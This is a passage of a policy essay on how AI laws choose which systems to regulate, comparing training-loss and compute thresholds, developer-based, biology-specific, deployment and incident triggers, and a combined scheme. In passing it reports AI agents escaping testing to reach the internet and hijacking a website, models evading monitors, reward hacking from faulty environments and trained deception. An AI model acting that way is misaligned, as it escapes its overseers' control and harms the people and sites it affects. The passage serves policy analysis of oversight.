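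Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. The first is that a developer could easily make its loss figure look worse, and the other two concern reinforcement learning.

Because pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. More recently, Cognition made SWE-2 by applying more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an existing model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already received a lot of it. The score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition did no pretraining for SWE-2, so a limit on pretraining loss would have applied only to the developer of Kimi K3.

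Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of artificial environments, each of which rewards some kind of result, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's argument applies only to limits on loss. A compute threshold that counts all training, as the American state laws do, gives companies no reason to prefer one stage of training to another, except that it favours whichever adds the most ability per operation.

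A limit on pretraining would also leave companies free to keep improving their methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, lists this among Anthropic's concerns. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of unused discoveries that could lead to very rapid progress if a company broke the limit, the limit was lifted, or someone stole the methods. They think today's pretrained models may be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support Pachocki's proposal, because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows, and because companies could add other limits later. Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal and suggested using other measurements as well, so much of his disagreement with Kaplan is about emphasis.

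### Why loss leaves out coupling

Developers measure loss on text that is fixed in advance. The model predicts a token, the program records the error, and the model then receives the correct token whatever it predicted. Because the model's predictions don't feed back into its later inputs, the measurement leaves out coupling by design.

In reinforcement learning and in a harness, the model's output affects its next input. A model that runs a faulty command receives an error message, and during training it can be rewarded for responding well. Predicting text written by people gives it less practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This may be one reason recent progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that the speed-up in AI abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and assign rewards automatically.

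Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. Loss measures only the first stage. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity cannot be used to predict what an agent will do "when handed an API key", a code that gives software access to an online service. He would test models in isolated environments to see whether they complete tasks and respect limits on their access.

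A regulator could use loss together with a full count of training compute. The loss would reflect better pretraining methods and the count would include reinforcement learning, but neither would measure what a model gains from using tools.

Kaplan would track loss but also measure the finished model. Faisal lists a general ability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic has begun to publish some related numbers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

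The general ability score would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, because testers would run the finished model, but it would reflect the effects of tools only if testers connected them. SWE-2 would need its own score, since Kimi K3's would be out of date. A better harness could make the old score just as misleading, without new training or a new model to prompt a test.

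## Triggers based on the developer, the use and the setting

Compute counts and capability tests can both miss a change of harness. But a law can also base duties on the company that builds AI systems, the field a system is designed for, the access it has in use, or an accident it has caused.

### Large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should cover companies rather than models. Their sample definition covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it.

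Their main reason is that much of the danger comes from outside any one model's training. A company can surround a model with software, give it more computing power to run on, or have dozens of small models work on parts of a task in parallel. In one of their examples, a company owns a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two could create a serious risk that neither poses alone. Connecting them would not change either model's training compute, but a rule for the whole company would cover the combination.

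A company-level rule also avoids having to define a "new model". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers could regularly report any dangerous abilities they find in their systems and disclose major decisions likely to add a lot of ability, such as building an existing model into a new system. A developer might then have to report a much better harness even if nobody had trained anything. They add that a trigger based on dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties, whereas a company can't escape a spending trigger by testing less.

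Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against thresholds based on generic measures of a developer's size. They noted that small companies can build influential and possibly risky models, as China's DeepSeek had done, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees compared with big businesses. A threshold based on total size could also cover a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

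Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only spending on AI research, which largely solves the problems with headcount and with other industries, but not the DeepSeek problem. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run at the European threshold costs about $14 million, so a company could pay for about 70 such runs a year before reaching $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become able to help many people make biological weapons. They are less worried about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one.

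Their definition would also leave out most small controllers, because it covers only research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company could spend $2 billion on racing-drone controllers like Swift's and still fall outside it.

SB 53's full duties apply only to developers that pass the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that pass only the compute threshold have lighter duties, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Requiring both conditions protects small firms, but a rich company can avoid the law by keeping every model below the threshold. If either condition were enough, the full duties would apply to that company and also to a small one that trained a very large model.

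### A lower threshold for biology

A compute threshold can also vary by field. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that training compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, which is a reason to set different thresholds for different types. The 2023 American executive order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. These sequences are strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA and proteins, and models trained on them can predict a protein's shape or design a new one.

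Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared this threshold with data up to January 2024. Training one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations, and more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The training compute of such models was growing eight- to tenfold a year. Most were free to download, and some came from universities, so a low threshold could affect people with little experience of regulation.

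The word "primarily" left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, had learned from protein and genetic databases but mostly from text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply to it. A larger model could contain far more biology and still be exempt. Epoch AI put the number of known protein sequences at about 7 billion, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens. Suppose an average sequence has 200 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and each one counts as a token:

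(7 × 10^9) × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

Proteins make up 14% of the training data, so training would use about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on them. That is 14 times the biological threshold, but the model would not be primarily biological or reach 10^26 FLOP. Applying the biological threshold to only the compute used on biological data would cover this model, but an inspector would need to know what was in the training data.

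A domain threshold also doesn't account for tools. A language model that can query a separate protein model may be more useful to an attacker than either model alone, yet connecting them adds no training compute. A special threshold for drones wouldn't help much either, because covering Swift would require one so low that a legislator might as well drop it and regulate every controller that flies a certain kind of drone.

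### What a system can reach

Deployment triggers depend on how people use a system. The number of users is the easiest to put into law. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user count suits harm that spreads through ordinary use, but it is a poor guide to what a system can do, since an agent that runs a city's water pumps may have only one user.

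The danger of a coupled system depends more directly on its access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how AI companies use their own models. A company may give its staff a version that complies with any request, let them connect it to private code, and let it start training runs. The public may be using the same underlying model as a chatbot that can do none of this.

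Current laws partly reflect this difference. California requires reports on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These reports cover only frontier models, so a model must still meet the compute threshold first. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute-threshold regimes it compared attached any duty to inference.

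European law goes further for complete systems. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), at least ten EU laws besides the AI Act may apply to an agent, depending on factors such as what it does, which data it handles and which systems it connects to. The paper pays particular attention to actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing outsiders, moving money or changing a live database. It argues that when a high-risk system's remaining risk is unacceptable, reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough and a person must be able to intervene first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring more evidence for riskier deployments. Systems that control infrastructure would need a formal safety analysis and independent attempts to make them fail.

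A deployment trigger can also depend on the number of copies in use, which a compute threshold doesn't measure, so the operator of a large drone fleet could have much heavier duties than the owner of a single drone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules about use can cover too much. They cite a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. On their reading, an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A short list of dangerous kinds of access would be much narrower, but it would not address their other objection, that training may give a model a tendency to deceive people, which its users will generally be unable to detect.

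The people responsible for a deployed system may also be unable to control it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act gives deployers only minimal duties of human oversight. It criticises the Act for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse what it does.

The Hugging Face incident shows another weakness of triggers based on intended access. OpenAI did not intend its agents to have internet access, so such a trigger would not have applied until they had escaped. Access rules therefore cannot replace precautions for highly capable models that are still in testing.

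### Incidents and near misses

An incident trigger does not require anyone to predict which systems will be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues point to transport, where American authorities collect reports of aircraft incidents and vehicle defects. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. A similar system for AI could reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, and it would work the same way for a tiny drone controller and a frontier model.

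The disadvantage is that something has to go wrong first. Reports of near misses reduce this problem. Suppose a type of agent causes, on average, one serious accident for every 300 near misses, and people report only a fifth of them. The regulator would still receive about 60 near-miss reports for each serious accident, many of them probably before the first one.

State AI laws provide little of this warning. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois share California's definition of a reportable incident, which mostly requires actual harm. Mission Local reports that California's law, SB 53, did not cover an incident in May in which autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

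Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow definition and widening it later, because too many reports can hide the important ones. Arnold and Llerena want a wider definition now, but only for reports that take little work. A law could satisfy both by requiring a brief notice of many events and a full account of a few. The government would still need staff to read the reports. The federal system for reporting cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. They also cite evidence that many people fail to report even when the law requires it.

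### Comparing the triggers

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use revenue or number of employees, while one meant to prevent misuse could use tests of the relevant abilities. A law aimed at large-scale disruption could use the number of people or businesses that depend on a model. They then ask when the figure becomes available, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

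They concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. They thought test results and observed impact were promising measures, but doubted that there were enough trustworthy tests yet. Developers of open models may also not know who uses them. They said governments should be able to replace whichever measure they choose, as well as change its threshold.

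| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Catches low-compute systems? | Catches a model made dangerous by its setting? | Burden on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, through companies that rent out chips | No | No | Low if the threshold is high |
| Tested capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if someone tests them | Only if the tests include a similar setting | High, because good tests are expensive |
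| Developer's revenue or AI spending | Usually | Partly, from company accounts | Only those of large developers | Only when a large developer is responsible for the setting | Very low |
| Domain, with its own compute threshold | Yes | Partly, but training data is often secret | Only those above the lower threshold | No | High for some university laboratories |
| Deployment and access | Not usually | More easily for machines in public than for private software | Yes | Yes, if the regulator knows about the deployment | Low for developers, but high for some small businesses that deploy AI |
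| Incidents | No | Often, because victims can report them | Yes, after the event | Yes, after the event | Low until something goes wrong |

Deployment and incident triggers are the best at catching small controllers and dangerous settings, but a regulator usually cannot apply them before training. Compute thresholds give early notice but miss those cases, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of trigger.

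### A combined scheme

Suppose a legislature adopted these rules:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the regulator.
2. The developer must test that model's dangerous abilities in several good harnesses, and the results determine which safeguards it needs.
3. Anyone who deploys an AI system, whatever its training compute, has separate duties if the system can do either of two things without a person approving each action. One is to control a machine that could kill a bystander. The other is to run commands on a live computer network.

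The deployer would have to register the system and the number of copies, name a responsible person, keep records of the system's actions, maintain a tested way to stop the system, and report near misses. Large fleets and systems that control infrastructure would also need an outside inspection. If a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP appeared repeatedly in incident reports, the regulator could order the tests in the second rule.

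The EU has versions of many of these rules, but they are spread across laws with different scopes. The scheme would treat the same controller differently in different settings:

| System and setting | Selected by compute? | Capability tests at first? | Access duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's controller in an enclosed indoor race | No | No | No |
| Swift's controller in one drone over a busy street | No | No | Yes |
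| Swift's controller in 1,000 such drones | No | No | Yes, with an outside inspection |
| 70-billion-parameter model in a chat window | No | No | No |
| The same model running commands on an isolated test computer | No | No | No |
| The same model running commands on a company's live network | No | No | Yes |

Swift's operator would have to show that the drone could be stopped safely over a street. Swift would probably fail an inspection, if only because it is sensitive to changes in lighting. In Europe, fully autonomous outdoor flights already need authorisation, so the main additions would be a fleet register and near-miss reporting.

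Nobody would register drones for an attack, but the scheme could still help if sellers had to check the registration of anyone placing a large order, or if the police could act against an unregistered fleet before anyone used it. Neither measure would stop someone from building a few drones at home. Military drones would need separate rules if the legislature kept the current legal exemptions.

For the language-model agent, the time spent on oversight depends mostly on how many actions need approval. Suppose a company's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% of them are hard to undo. Approving those 20 actions at three minutes each takes an hour. If the law also required approval for routine changes to files, and these brought the total to 30% of actions, staff would have to approve 600 actions a day, which would take 30 hours. They would soon start approving actions without reading them.

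The third rule would therefore let a company avoid the access duties only if a person really approved each action, which few companies would find practical. Most would register the agent and reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests pausing only the steps that depend on an action awaiting approval, so that the agent can continue with the rest, though this wouldn't save the reviewer any time.

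An agent's access can also change after registration, for example when an employee connects a new tool or the agent finds an unexpected way to combine existing ones. The same paper recommends regular records of an agent's tools, memory and rules, so that its provider can tell when it no longer matches the assessed system. For a small business, keeping those records might cost more than the agent saves.

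### Finding out who has deployed what

The compute filter would cover fairly few developers, but the access duties could apply to very many organisations. If 100,000 organisations deployed such systems and the regulator could inspect 500 a year, it would visit each one about once every 200 years. It would have to rely mostly on honest registration and on reports from employees, suppliers and victims.

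There is little reason to expect full compliance. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many then published nothing. Even the much smaller group covered by SB 53 is hard to supervise. Mission Local quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan telling the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an index of 30 AI agents in which fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations.

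Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with systems that companies use internally. Regulators need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it, but often only the company can tell them. Public products at least attract complaints, press coverage and independent research. New York's registration requirement helps identify developers, but not the systems they use internally.

A register of hardware would help only with the largest deployments. The revoked American order required owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. The small Qwen model that Lewis improved with a better harness can run on cheap hardware that no such register would include.

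Other businesses could do some of the checking. A bank or cloud provider could refuse to serve unregistered agents, much as a drone seller could check a large order. This would work for agents that need the business's permission, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who downloads an open model, connects it to a free hacking harness and breaks into a network.

If that model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, the combined scheme would probably miss it until victims reported the attacks. The regulator could then order tests and warn likely targets, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They consider strict limits on possessing such models a serious threat to personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international cooperation. They support, with the least hesitation,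 a massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.
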